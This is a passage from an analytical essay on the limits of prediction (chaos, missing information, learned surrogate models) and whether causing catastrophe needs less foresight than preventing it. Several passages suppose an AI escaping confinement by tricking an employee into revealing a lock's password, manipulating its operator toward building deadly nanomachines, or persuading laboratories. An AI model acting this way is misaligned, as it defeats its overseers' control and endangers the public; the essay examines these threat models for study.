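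*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses the example of three round disks near the top of a pinball table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimeters, and the gap L between any two is 5 centimeters. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart.

1. They hit the curved edge at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The angle between those directions is at least d/R.
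2. Each ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, so their paths now differ by twice that angle.
3. The balls travel at least a distance L to the next disk, and by then the gap between them is at least (2L/R) × d.

With these measurements, the gap grows at least fivefold per bounce. An error the size of an atom, 10^−10 meters, reaches 2.4 centimeters after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the center of the next disk while the other missed it. Measuring the starting position a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces, since ln(1,000,000) / ln(5) is about 8.6.

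Heninger also argues that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This limit is too strict, because the uncertainty principle restricts heavy objects much less than light ones. For an 80-gram steel ball, it would allow a precision of around 10^−17 meters. That extra precision would extend the forecast by only about ten bounces, and the jostling of atoms on the surfaces of the ball and disks would ruin the forecast before then.

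### The weather's horizon

For weather, the formula overestimates how far ahead forecasts can reach, because smaller errors grow faster. Suppose an error in a large storm system takes eight days to ruin a forecast, an error half that size takes four days to grow into the larger one, an error half that size again takes two days, and so on. The total is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ..., which never exceeds 16 days however small the first error is. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to argue that the atmosphere has a fixed limit of this kind, at about two weeks.

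In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig used ICON, a physics-based weather model, to test how far reducing starting errors can extend the forecast horizon. They ran sets of five forecasts from almost identical starting states and measured the horizon as the time the forecasts took to drift apart by a fixed amount. It lengthened steadily as starting errors shrank to about a tenth of today's level. Further reductions gained less and less, and the horizon leveled off at 12 to 13 days. Tiny errors grew fastest in storm clouds, where they can completely change the cloud pattern within 6 to 12 hours, and then spread to larger weather systems.

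Estimates of how far ahead weather can be predicted vary with the model and with how much error counts as failure. Hakim (2025) cites earlier simulations by Selz and colleagues that gave a limit of about 17 days, five days beyond the current range of the leading operational model. At the recent rate of progress, forecasters would need another 40 to 50 years to reach it. Other simulations give more than 20 days for the tropics.

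*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) is the main challenge to these estimates. Vonich and Hakim repeatedly adjusted the starting state of GraphCast, a learned weather model, to make its forecast match the weather that followed. The adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the adjusted forecasts stayed useful for about 27 days. They conclude that large weather patterns may be much less sensitive to small-scale errors than Lorenz thought.

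But Vonich and Hakim could find these starting states only because they already knew the outcome. Some of the adjustments seem to have compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. When they gave the same starting states to a different learned model, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Selz and Craig trust physics-based models more on this question, because none of the learned models they tested reproduced the growth of tiny errors realistically. Two weeks or slightly more is still the best estimate of the limit, though it is less certain than the pinball result.

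### Chaos in brains

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) extends the argument to people. Part of its case is well established. Researchers have found chaos in individual neurons, small networks of neurons and the neurons of sense organs, although all of these can also behave non-chaotically. When neurons are chaotic, small errors typically almost triple in less than a second.

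This chaos may make people's behaviour unpredictable, but that is a conjecture. Recordings of a whole brain's electrical activity look irregular, but researchers can rarely tell whether the cause is chaos or noise. No one knows whether errors at the scale of atoms grow until they affect a person's actions or average out before then. AI Impacts thinks that some aspects of human behaviour are probably impossible to predict. In those respects, even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. An AI then couldn't find the perfect thing to say to someone by testing sentences on a simulated copy of their brain.

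The conjecture can't be right about all behaviour, though it may be right about some. In the survey test described earlier, people gave the same answers 81% of the time after two weeks, which is more than a million seconds, even though their neurons had not repeated the same pattern of firing.

Manipulation may not need precise prediction. A con artist watches how the victim reacts and changes the story, or gives up and tries someone else. AI Impacts suggested that even a superintelligence might not be much better at manipulation than people are. It proposed checking how far the most effective human brainwashing goes, but had not done so.

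### Facts nobody observed

Even in a world without chaos, a forecaster can't work out facts that have left no trace in its data. titotal imagines an AI company employee who spends a week chatting with a new AI. The employee has also set a password of at most ten characters on a lock that keeps the AI off the internet. titotal asks whether the AI could guess the password on the first try, given only the chat and a month of computing.

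If the password uses only digits and upper- and lower-case letters, there are about 8 × 10^17 possibilities. The AI can do better than a random guess, because people prefer some passwords to others and the chat will show which languages the employee speaks. By Bayes' rule,

P(password | chat) = P(password) × P(chat | password) / P(chat)

If the employee would have written the same messages whatever the password was, the last two terms cancel and the chat doesn't help the AI guess it. If one person in a thousand uses the most common password, the AI's best guess in that case has a 0.1% chance of being right, and no amount of computing can raise that chance.

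titotal adds a version in which the AI learns that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. This sounds like a large clue, but the family adopted the cat from someone who had already named it. The AI would have to infer how a stranger named cats 20 years ago from the way the employee chats now.

Even a physicist who could solve the Schrödinger equation exactly couldn't give the exact band gap of a particular block of silicon without knowing its temperature and impurities. Much of what the simulated cells and societies lacked was similar information, such as the rate of a reaction or what happened to someone that morning.

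Missing information is often easier to deal with than chaos because someone can go and find it. An AI that wanted the password could trick the employee into typing it, and a laboratory can measure the silicon. But gathering information can alert other people, so a plan that depends on unobserved facts can't be both certain to work and completely hidden.

### Computational irreducibility

Some systems are hard to predict even when the forecaster knows their rules and starting state exactly, because there is no general shortcut through their steps. Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

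One of Wolfram's best-known examples, Rule 30, starts with a row of cells that are all white except for one black cell. The color of each cell in the next row depends on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbors. The rule fits on one line, but the colors down the center of the pattern look random. Nobody knows a shortcut to the color of the millionth cell in that column, so a program has to compute the rows above it.

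Irreducibility is a weaker limit than chaos because a fast enough computer can go through the steps before the real system does. This stops working when the system is as fast and complicated as the computer, for example when a forecaster tries to predict a world full of equally powerful computers.

Wolfram also argues in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that every irreducible system must contain infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", features that someone can predict without going through every step. For example, the Rule 30 pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step, so after a million steps it is 2,000,001 cells wide. Similarly, an engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Wolfram thinks that brains survive by using such pockets, that science progresses by finding more of them, and that larger minds might use many more than we do.

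Because an irreducible system still has infinitely many pockets of reducibility, irreducibility doesn't prove that an AI can't predict something useful about it. But there may be no pocket that answers a given question. For example, knowing the width of Rule 30's pattern doesn't help someone who needs the color of one cell.

### Predicting averages

People often care more about averages than about the exact course of events. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Chaos therefore does little harm to the choices of a planner that ranks plans by their average score, as long as those averages stay predictable.

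Heninger and Johnson agree that past averages can help predict relatively simple chaotic systems, but they describe two kinds of chaos where this may fail. In the first, the averages change unpredictably over time. In the second, the system can settle into one of several long-term patterns, depending on small differences at the start. For example, a shallow lake can stay clear or murky for years under the same conditions, so past averages from clear lakes would be a poor guide to one that is about to turn murky. In a social example, some songs became hits in one Music Lab world and failed in another.

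### Steering instead of forecasting

Critics of the pinball argument accept its arithmetic but deny that it limits how well anyone can play. Someone who can act while the ball is moving doesn't have to predict all its bounces in advance.

Suppose a player could nudge the ball before every bounce and place it to within a tenth of a millimeter. By the next disk the error would be roughly half a millimeter, and another nudge would reduce it again. The player could keep the ball among the disks indefinitely by correcting errors faster than they grow, whereas predicting 12 bounces from the start takes atomic precision.

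Fusion researchers use magnets to confine plasma, a hot gas of charged particles that would otherwise escape almost at once. A control system keeps adjusting the magnets, which can hold the plasma in place for minutes at a time. A faster controller can work with less accurate predictions and weaker pushes, because errors have less time to grow.

Real pinball players have only flippers, so they mostly avoid the disks. Heninger describes how professionals catch the ball and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They score far more than beginners, even though they can't predict a ball bouncing between the disks any better. An AI could likewise choose a plan whose important steps are all predictable. Similarly, a government can stop subsidizing houses on exposed coasts without being able to forecast hurricanes months ahead.

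The critics add that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning. If planning required predicting every chaotic system along the way, people could not have landed on the Moon. The important questions are how many predictable patterns people have not yet found and whether an AI could find them. Nobody has shown that few remain, and AlphaFold 2 found some that biologists had missed for decades.

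I think the critics are right that chaos doesn't set a general limit on what an intelligent agent can achieve. But steering, like the monthly replanning described earlier, works only while the agent can keep observing the system and undo its errors. AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their interventions daily. If they stopped, the weather would soon become as unpredictable as before.

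### Which plans suffer most

These limits matter most for a long plan that depends on particular events and that nobody can monitor or correct. AI Impacts describes an extreme case. An AI confined to a computer says something that makes its operator use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends with factories building deadly nanomachines. Such a plan is hopeless at any level of intelligence, because it would pass through many chaotic systems and the AI could not correct its course.

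An AI that stays in contact with the people it is using has a much easier task, because it can ask a second laboratory if the first refuses and doesn't need to know in advance which one will agree.

A well-meaning AI faces the same limits. For example, it might try to restore a forest by releasing a self-spreading fungus that kills an invasive insect. Whether the fungus dies out or spreads to other insects could depend on which insects it happens to infect in the first few weeks.

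## Learned models that predict without simulating

A planner could avoid most of the computing that simulation requires by using a learned surrogate, a model trained on past data or simulations that predicts a result directly, without going through the steps that produce it. Surrogates are the strongest objection to the second premise of the ordering claim, because some already give answers that would take a simulation millions of times more computing.

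Protein folding is the best example. In 1999 IBM announced Blue Gene, a $100 million project to build a computer that could perform 10^15 operations a second, mainly to study protein folding. IBM expected the machine to need about a year to simulate the folding of one protein, which comes to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. In 2021 John Jumper and colleagues reported that AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape of a medium-sized protein in about a minute on one GPU, after a search for related proteins. That minute of computation takes at most about 10^16 FLOP, a few million times less than the simulation. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2's typical error in backbone position was about one ångström (a tenth of a nanometer, roughly the width of an atom), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

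Predicting a protein's folded shape doesn't require the vast computers needed to simulate its folding. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over several decades. It also uses the sequences of related proteins, which contain clues about the shape because when two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other. It is much less accurate with fewer than about 30 related sequences. It also can't answer every question that a good simulation could. In 2023 Marina Pak and colleagues found little or no correlation between its output and how much a single mutation stabilises or destabilises a protein.

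### How a surrogate avoids the scaling exponent

Researchers usually train a surrogate in four steps:

1. Run the expensive method, or an experiment, on n examples, and record each input x with its result y.
2. Set up a neural network f that turns x into a guess, f(x).
3. Adjust the network's internal numbers, a little at a time, to reduce the average of (f(x) − y)² over the examples.
4. Test the network on examples kept out of step 3.

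The total amount of computation is then

n × (one run of the expensive method) + training + (number of questions) × (one run of the network)

The compute-intensive method's scaling exponent affects only the first term, and researchers do that computation only once. For example, OMol25 is a public collection of 101 million DFT calculations on molecules that anyone can use to train models. Producing it took at least 6 billion processor-hours, or about 9 × 10^23 FLOP at the speed titotal's example implies for one processor core. That is less than 1% of the compute used in a frontier training run.

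Many of these models are machine-learned potentials, which predict energy and forces from the positions of atoms. Mehdizadeh and Schindler (2025), in *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, timed 19 of them at 6 to 267 milliseconds per structure, compared with minutes or hours for DFT. A typical potential calculates each atom's contribution from nearby atoms, so doubling the number of atoms roughly doubles the computation. The exponent is therefore about 1, even if the potential was trained to reproduce a method with an exponent of 7.

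The original method takes too much computation to run on large systems, so the potential is trained only on small ones. When a chemist applies it to a large protein, nobody can run the original method to check the answer.

### A density functional and a hurricane model

A surrogate can also replace one part of a calculation, such as the term in DFT's energy that chemists have to approximate. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network called Skala to supply that term, using about 400,000 energy differences from more accurate methods. Its average error on GMTKN55, a standard set of chemistry tests, is 2.8 kcal/mol. Skala is more accurate than the leading hybrid functionals, which add a quantum ingredient that takes more computation, and its computing time still grows as N^3. More training data improves its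 accuracy without making it slower to run.

In *Beyond the Ground State*, Trushin and Kühne (2026) tested Skala on molecules that have absorbed energy, which it had not been trained for. They calculated the energies of two kinds of excited state, singlets and triplets, for 12 small molecules. With the better of two calculation methods, Skala's average error was 0.17 electronvolts for singlets and 0.06 for triplets, less than half the error of any of the three conventional functionals.

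But Skala was worse than PBE0, a conventional hybrid, at predicting the gap between the two states. Its average error was 0.18 electronvolts, compared with 0.085 for PBE0. PBE0 underestimates both energies by similar amounts, so its errors mostly cancel. In the same way, a world model with smaller errors can rank plans less accurately if its errors vary more from plan to plan.

Learned models have also done well in weather forecasting. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model whose three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, 2026) compares it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts through September 6 of the 2026 season. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30%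 at five days, and predicted their strength about as accurately.

Forecasters can train a weather model on decades of records and check it against new weather every day. They also don't use it to predict what would happen if someone intervened. Its input describes the state of the atmosphere but not any action someone might take, so a planner couldn't use it to compare ways of weakening a hurricane.

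Unusual storms are harder to predict. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above from the training data of another learned weather model. The retrained model could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

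### Chemistry the models had not seen

A surrogate is out of distribution when it faces cases unlike those in its training data. Lee and Dieng (2025), in *Are Neural Scaling Laws Leading Quantum Chemistry Astray?*, tested this with H2, the simplest molecule. They trained networks of several sizes on stable molecules, and the networks' errors on unseen stable molecules fell steadily as the training data grew.

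Lee and Dieng then used the networks to predict the energy of H2 as its two atoms move apart. The correct curve has a deep valley at about 0.77 ångströms, and pulling the atoms apart from there takes 109 kcal/mol. The networks predicted an almost flat line with a slight peak where the valley should be. Using larger networks or training on additional stable molecules didn't help. Training on a different dataset, which included some molecules with partly broken bonds, gave a curve of roughly the right shape.

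Lee and Dieng also tested five of the most accurate potentials, four of them trained on OMol25. These did well on H2, but several gave kinks or absurd energies for other two-atom molecules, such as lithium and fluorine. The last test was to predict the energy of two bare protons, which should be positive at every distance because protons repel each other. All five predicted a negative energy, around −500 kcal/mol, even when the protons were far apart.

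Chemists rarely need the energy of two protons with no electrons, so this failure may do little harm in ordinary use. But it shows that a model can predict the energies of millions of molecules well without learning Coulomb's law, which a physics student could apply to any two charges.

Mehdizadeh and Schindler's benchmark shows how much depends on the choice of training data. They asked their 19 potentials how much energy it takes to split a crystal and expose new surfaces, and compared the answers with DFT for 36,718 surfaces. Three of the results make the point (errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt per square ångström):

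| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Guessing the mean every time | 33.8 |
| EquiformerV2, trained on catalyst data | 68.1 |
| EquiformerV2, trained on a broad range of distorted crystals | 6.4 |

The catalyst data came from 265 million calculations, so the model had plenty of examples. Mehdizadeh and Schindler suspect that it failed because those examples showed only molecules on surfaces, never the inside of a whole crystal. Calculating the energy needed to split a crystal requires the crystal's energy before the split.

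### Virtual cells

In biology, a "virtual cell" is a model that predicts how an intervention, such as turning off one gene or adding a drug, changes the activity of a cell's genes. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, runs a yearly competition for such models. According to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the models in the first competition did not yet consistently beat simple baselines. When scored by average error across all genes, almost every model did worse than the baseline.

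The 2026 competition was harder (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). Teams had to predict the effects of turning down particular genes in six human cell lines, but could see only the undisturbed cells. Arc chose this task because many important cells, such as rare types and diseased cells that don't grow well in a dish, are difficult or impossible to experiment on directly.

A score of 0 meant doing no better than predicting the same average response for every gene, and 1 meant matching the results as well as a repeat of the real experiment. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median score of 0.071 on the public leaderboard. According to a Chinese news report, DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a team from the DNA sequencing company Illumina won with 0.4399, and the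 top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers. Illumina (2026) credits the win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a large collection of cell data.

A single score can also hide the errors that matter most to a planner. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six such models and three simple baselines on unfamiliar cells, genes and drugs. On cancer cells unlike those in the training data, the overall correlation between the models' predictions and the real response fell by only 3%. But the overlap between the 50 genes the models expected to change most and the 50 that actually changed most fell by 21%. For new drugs, two of the models predicted the direction of a gene's change correctly about 81% of the time. However, the changes they predicted were on average less than a third of the real size, so someone relying on them might correctly foresee a side effect but badly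 underestimate it.

Mao and colleagues also tested the models on interventions on pairs of genes that were not paired in the training data. Random guessing would get the direction of change wrong half the time. Among the genes that responded most strongly, the models got it wrong in about 23% of cases when the training data included both members of the pair in other experiments, 29% when it included only one, and 36% when it included neither.

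### Why untried plans are harder

A surrogate's test score is an average over its test cases, which may differ from the cases that matter to a planner. Suppose a surrogate has an error of 1 on 99.9% of its test cases and 100 on the other 0.1%. Its average error is only about 1.1, but if a planner evaluates an unusual plan in that 0.1%, the error will be 100.

A wide search makes this more likely. It tends to select plans whose value the surrogate overestimates (the optimizer's curse), and the surrogate's largest errors tend to be far from its training data. The planner can therefore choose the plans for which the surrogate's predictions are least accurate.

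Ghosh (2026) points out in *Reduced-Order Models* that a model trained only by observing a controlled system also learns the habits of whoever controls it, and will generally mispredict the effects of actions outside those habits. If the operators of a data center turn up the cooling whenever the servers run hot, their records will show strong cooling alongside high temperatures, and a model could learn that cooling heats the room. More records of the same kind won't fix this. The operators would have to vary the cooling for reasons unrelated to the temperature and record the results.

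### Models that decline to answer

An unreliable surrogate is much less dangerous if it flags the predictions that the planner shouldn't rely on. For systems where mistakes are unacceptable, Ghosh proposes that a model either predict the consequence of each action within a certified tolerance or signal that it can't.

A common way to detect unreliable predictions is to train several models and see whether they disagree. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested this on 3.76 million molecules that the models had not trained on. They called a prediction reliable if its error was below 1.64 kcal/mol, which was true for 60% of the molecules. Labeling every prediction reliable would therefore be right 60% of the time. Using disagreement among four models to judge reliability was right only 57.6% of the time, partly because models trained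 on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

The paper's own method, PROBE, uses a small additional network that reads a potential's internal representation of each atom. It correctly classified the potential's predictions as reliable or unreliable 71.6% of the time overall, and 93.2% of the time on the 24% of molecules where it was most confident. In that group, the predictions it classified as reliable had an average error of 0.7 kcal/mol, compared with 10.2 kcal/mol for those it classified as unreliable.

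*Active rejection enables reliable generalization of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses among several potentials for each structure and rejects the structure if none seems good enough. The researchers calibrated it with about 18,000 accurate quantum calculations, equal to 0.2% of the number of structures they wanted to label. With five potentials, the system accepted 77% of the structures in the calibration set, and about 93% of the accepted predictions met the accuracy target.

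These warnings are useful, though they fall well short of Ghosh's standard. The networks that give them are also learned, so they can fail on unfamiliar cases too. A planner can usually drop a plan whose results its model can't reliably predict, but sometimes every option is unfamiliar. In the first weeks of a new pandemic, for example, the model might have no reliable prediction for closing schools or for leaving them open.

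### Collecting the missing data

A planner can collect new data to correct its model. Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, took a potential trained on solid crystals and applied it to an unfamiliar liquid. Its energies were off by 21 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. They used the potential to simulate the liquid, ran density functional theory (DFT) calculations on about ten snapshots, retrained the potential on the results, then repeated the process. After five rounds and 50 calculations, the error had fallen to 6 meV per atom.

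When Wong and Yang instead took all 50 snapshots from simulations with the original potential, the error fell only to 10, and later simulations produced chemical reactions that should not have happened. Simulations with the original potential had rarely reached the arrangements it was wrong about, so they offered few chances to correct its errors. To improve its model efficiently, a planner therefore has to keep testing the latest version's predictions.

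Broader training data has helped as well. In *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, Hart and Pursley (2026) tested 14 potentials on 1.45 million metallic structures from a DFT database that none of them had trained on. The newer potentials, which had mostly trained on a large set of distorted and heated crystals, had average errors of 18 to 36 meV per atom. The older ones, trained on smaller datasets, had errors of up to 127 meV per atom. After an adjustment for differences in convention, the best potential agreed with the database about as closely as a second DFT database did, so better agreement with DFT would be hard to measure.

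AI systems can also improve the methods themselves. Wang and colleagues had a team of AI agents work on the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge for 34 days, guided by short messages from people with little experience in the field. The agents raised the score from 0.104 to 0.234 for about $7,700, and their final entry scored 0.220 on three cell lines held back until the end. Most of the large gains came after the team or the agents changed how the system tested its ideas. New public datasets also helped, but the winning score was still twice as high. Better methods can get more out of existing data, but the competition results suggest that new experiments are still very valuable.

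### How much the gap shrinks

In chemistry, surrogates shrink the gap a lot. Because chemists know the basic equation, they can calculate training data for molecules no one has made and check doubtful predictions with a slower method. At 8 milliseconds each, the 100 million calculations in Chan's drug-binding estimate would take about nine days on one GPU, compared with 190 years at a minute each. A protein in water has many more atoms than the surfaces in Mehdizadeh and Schindler's test, however, so each calculation would probably take longer. The remaining difficulties are mostly with large systems and strongly interacting electrons, where the slower method may be unreliable too. These difficulties could delay a particular plan, but they are a weak reason to expect a long gap for chemistry in general.

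Learned models have helped with some predictions in biology more than others. AlphaFold 2 can accurately predict the shapes of most natural proteins. Designing new proteins is less reliable. In 2023 Joseph Watson, David Baker and colleagues used a learned model to design proteins that would bind to five chosen targets, and about 19% of the designs they tested worked. That is a high success rate for a laboratory that can test 95 designs per target, but a planner that had to be right the first time would usually fail.

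Predicting what an intervention does to a whole cell is much less advanced, as the winning score of 0.44 suggests. Progress could be fast for cells that grow in a dish, because laboratories can test thousands of interventions on them. It will probably be slower for human bodies and slower still for ecosystems, where an experiment can take years and may do lasting damage.

Surrogates are least useful for predicting how societies will behave. They can predict the average results of survey experiments and customers' purchases a week ahead, because both involve many similar cases and quick feedback. But nobody has an equation that could supply training data about untried laws, and a surrogate trained on simulated people will reproduce the simulation's mistakes. People may also change their behaviour once someone acts on the prediction. A government can get around some of this by trying a new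 benefit in ten towns and retraining its model on the results, but it can't run a similar trial of a treaty that works only if every country signs.

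## Why causing harm can take less prediction than avoiding it

Learned models make prediction easier for everyone, including people who want to do harm. The ordering claim therefore also needs its third premise, that catastrophic harm takes far less prediction than careful planning does. People often defend this premise by saying that it is easier to break things than to build or protect them. They have several reasons for saying this, some better than others.

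### Why breaking things might be easier

A complex system usually has many more broken states than working ones. If a machine needs all of its 100 parts, and each part either works or doesn't, the machine works in only one of its 2^100 possible states. Someone who wants to stop the machine doesn't have to understand it, because almost any change would stop it.

Counting states can mislead, though, because many systems tolerate some damage. In 2004 Haiwei Guo, Juno Choe and Lawrence Loeb estimated that a random change to one amino acid disables a certain human enzyme about 34% of the time. The enzyme usually still works after one change, but if each change independently had the same chance of disabling it, it would still work after ten only about 1.6% of the time. Random changes are also far more likely to damage an enzyme than to improve it.

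Sometimes a single failure is enough to cause widespread harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Nobody planned this, and causing it didn't require a model of how airlines work. The disruption spread widely because so many organisations relied on the same program, but most of the computers were working again within about ten days.

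Some harms spread by themselves. If every infected person infects two others, one case leads to more than 8 billion new cases in the 33rd round of infection, and whoever started the outbreak never had to predict who would meet whom. In reality, growth slows as people become immune or avoid each other, and many outbreaks die out early. If the number of people each case infects varies randomly around an average of two, about one outbreak in five dies out by chance.

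Bad prediction can make a self-spreading harm worse. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program that disabled thousands of computers on the internet. He apparently meant it to spread quietly but misjudged how fast it would copy itself.

An attacker can also reuse what other people have built. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and anyone who gained control of one would not have to redo the physics research behind it. However, governments guard them closely, and getting past the people and security systems may take a good deal of prediction.

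In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) uses "recipes for ruin" to mean cheap, simple procedures that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. He knows of none today, but expects people to discover some eventually. Whether such a recipe works can depend on the conditions where it is used. For example, a disease that devastates one population may do little harm to another that is already immune.

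Finally, an attacker who fails can often try again. But repeated attempts help much less if they all have the same flaw. In 1944 and 1945 Japan released about 9,000 bomb-carrying balloons toward North America, partly to start forest fires. They killed six people, all in one incident in Oregon. The winds that carried the balloons were strongest in winter, when the forests were too wet to burn easily.

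### A thousand things to protect

Suppose a defender has to protect 1,000 power stations, and each has a 99.9% chance of getting through the year without a failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that every station gets through is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

Now suppose an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts to cause a disaster, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

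1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.99996

The attacker doesn't have to predict which attempt will work. To raise the 37% to 99%, the defender would have to make each station 99.999% reliable, which means preventing even problems that would occur at a given station only once in thousands of years.

Part of this contrast comes from the choice of numbers, since 1% is ten times 0.1%. If each attempt had only a 0.1% chance, the attacker would succeed 63% of the time, which leaves the defender's 37%. The rest of the contrast arises because the defender has to succeed every time, while the attacker needs to succeed only once.

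Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Situation | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Defender protects 1,000 stations at 99.9% each | 37% |
| Each station also has an equally reliable, independent backup | 99.9% |
| One failure in ten disables the backup too | 90% |
| Attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts at 1% each | 99.996% |
| All the attempts use one method, which has a 1% chance of working at all | At most 1% |
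| After each failed attempt, the defender has a 5% chance of stopping the attacker for good | 17% |

Repair also helps. If each station fails about once every 1,000 days and nobody fixes it, about two-thirds will be out of service after three years. If crews can fix a station in a day, only about one of the 1,000 stations will be out at any time.

Losing one power station is not a catastrophe. If each of 1,000 stations had a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, and a disaster required at least ten to fail in the same year, independent failures would cause a disaster with a probability of about one in nine million per year. But if all the stations ran the same software and always failed together, there would be a 0.1% chance each year of losing all 1,000. The average number of failures would be the same, but a disaster would be about 9,000 times as likely. An attacker who wants a catastrophe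 therefore usually needs something that spreads, or a weakness that many targets share.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, who later co-wrote the good regulator theorem, gave a more general version of the defender's problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He described regulation as a game played on a table:

1. A disturbance picks a row.
2. The regulator sees which row it is and picks a column.
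3. The entry where they meet is the outcome.

Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. If there are nine disturbances and three responses, each outcome appears at most three times in the whole table. It can therefore cover at most three of the nine rows, so the regulator can't reduce the number of different outcomes below three. In general,

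number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator that can accept only one outcome needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances, and it has to tell the disturbances apart. An attacker only has to find one disturbance for which the regulator has no good response.

In an exercise by Ashby, a general faces ten enemy divisions. Describing what each division does takes a million bits a day, but the general's ten signallers can pass on only 576,000 bits a day in total. The general can therefore learn less than 6% of what the enemy is doing.

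A real general can still win, because most of those details make no difference to the battle. Ashby allowed for this. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes is k times smaller. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn call this buffering and point out that a popular, stricter version of the law is wrong because it leaves buffering out. Their example is a bacterium that finds food and avoids many kinds of poison with only two actions, moving at random more often or less often.

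Buffering helps defenders who can't predict much. A large store of grain, for example, is useful whether the harvest fails because of drought, disease or war. An attacker who needs one exact result, such as putting a particular person in power, can also be at a disadvantage, because they have to respond to everything that might prevent it.

### How much a controller has to know

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a related limit in 2000. They measured uncertainty about a system by its entropy in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared controllers that act blindly with controllers that first observe the system, and showed that

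largest cut in entropy with observation ≤ largest cut without it + information the controller has about the system

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller can't make "off" more likely. A controller that sees the switch gains one bit of information and can make sure it ends up off. Making sure 1,000 independent switches like this all end up off takes 1,000 bits. Someone who wants to disturb 1,000 switches that are already off needs no information about them, and can toss a coin to decide whether to flip each one.

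Controlling a chaotic system requires continually gathering information. In the pinball example, errors grow at least fivefold with each bounce. If a player's nudges don't change that growth, the player needs at least 2.3 bits of new information per bounce to keep the uncertainty from growing. A player who wants to lose the ball doesn't need that information and can leave the flippers alone.

An important exception to the limit is that some blind actions also reduce entropy. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* mentions the hand brake, which a driver can use without measuring anything. Fuses and sea walls protect people in a similar way. Low entropy also isn't always good, as the example of the airport where every plane crashed shows.

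The theorem therefore supports the claim that keeping a system in a small set of good states takes a continuing supply of information, unless actions chosen without observing the system are enough. It doesn't show that harm is always easier. It also covers only information about the system's current state. If the effects of its actions are unknown, a controller also needs a world model.

### Nuclear weapons

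The history of nuclear weapons is probably the best evidence that people can build something enormously destructive before they can predict its effects. The Los Alamos laboratory did the design calculations for the first bombs with about 25 people at desk calculators and a set of IBM punched-card accounting machines. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes a race that the physicist Richard Feynman organised between the people and the machines. The people nearly kept pace for two days, until they got tired.

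Archer (2017) said in a talk that the laboratory's early calculations ran at about three operations a second. At that speed, even 100 calculators running nonstop for two years would do only about 2 × 10^10 operations. One of the GPUs that simulated the minimal cell could do as many in about a thousandth of a second. Archer (2021) notes in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* that Los Alamos still buys some of the world's largest supercomputers for the main problem its punched-card machines worked on in 1944.

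But these figures greatly understate how much prediction the bomb took. According to Lewis, the computing effort was one of the most extensive up to that time and was vital to the project's success. The physicists also relied on many experiments, including a full-scale test in July 1945, and the project employed more than 100,000 people. Although they needed accurate predictions about the device itself, they could build it without predicting what nuclear weapons would do to the world.

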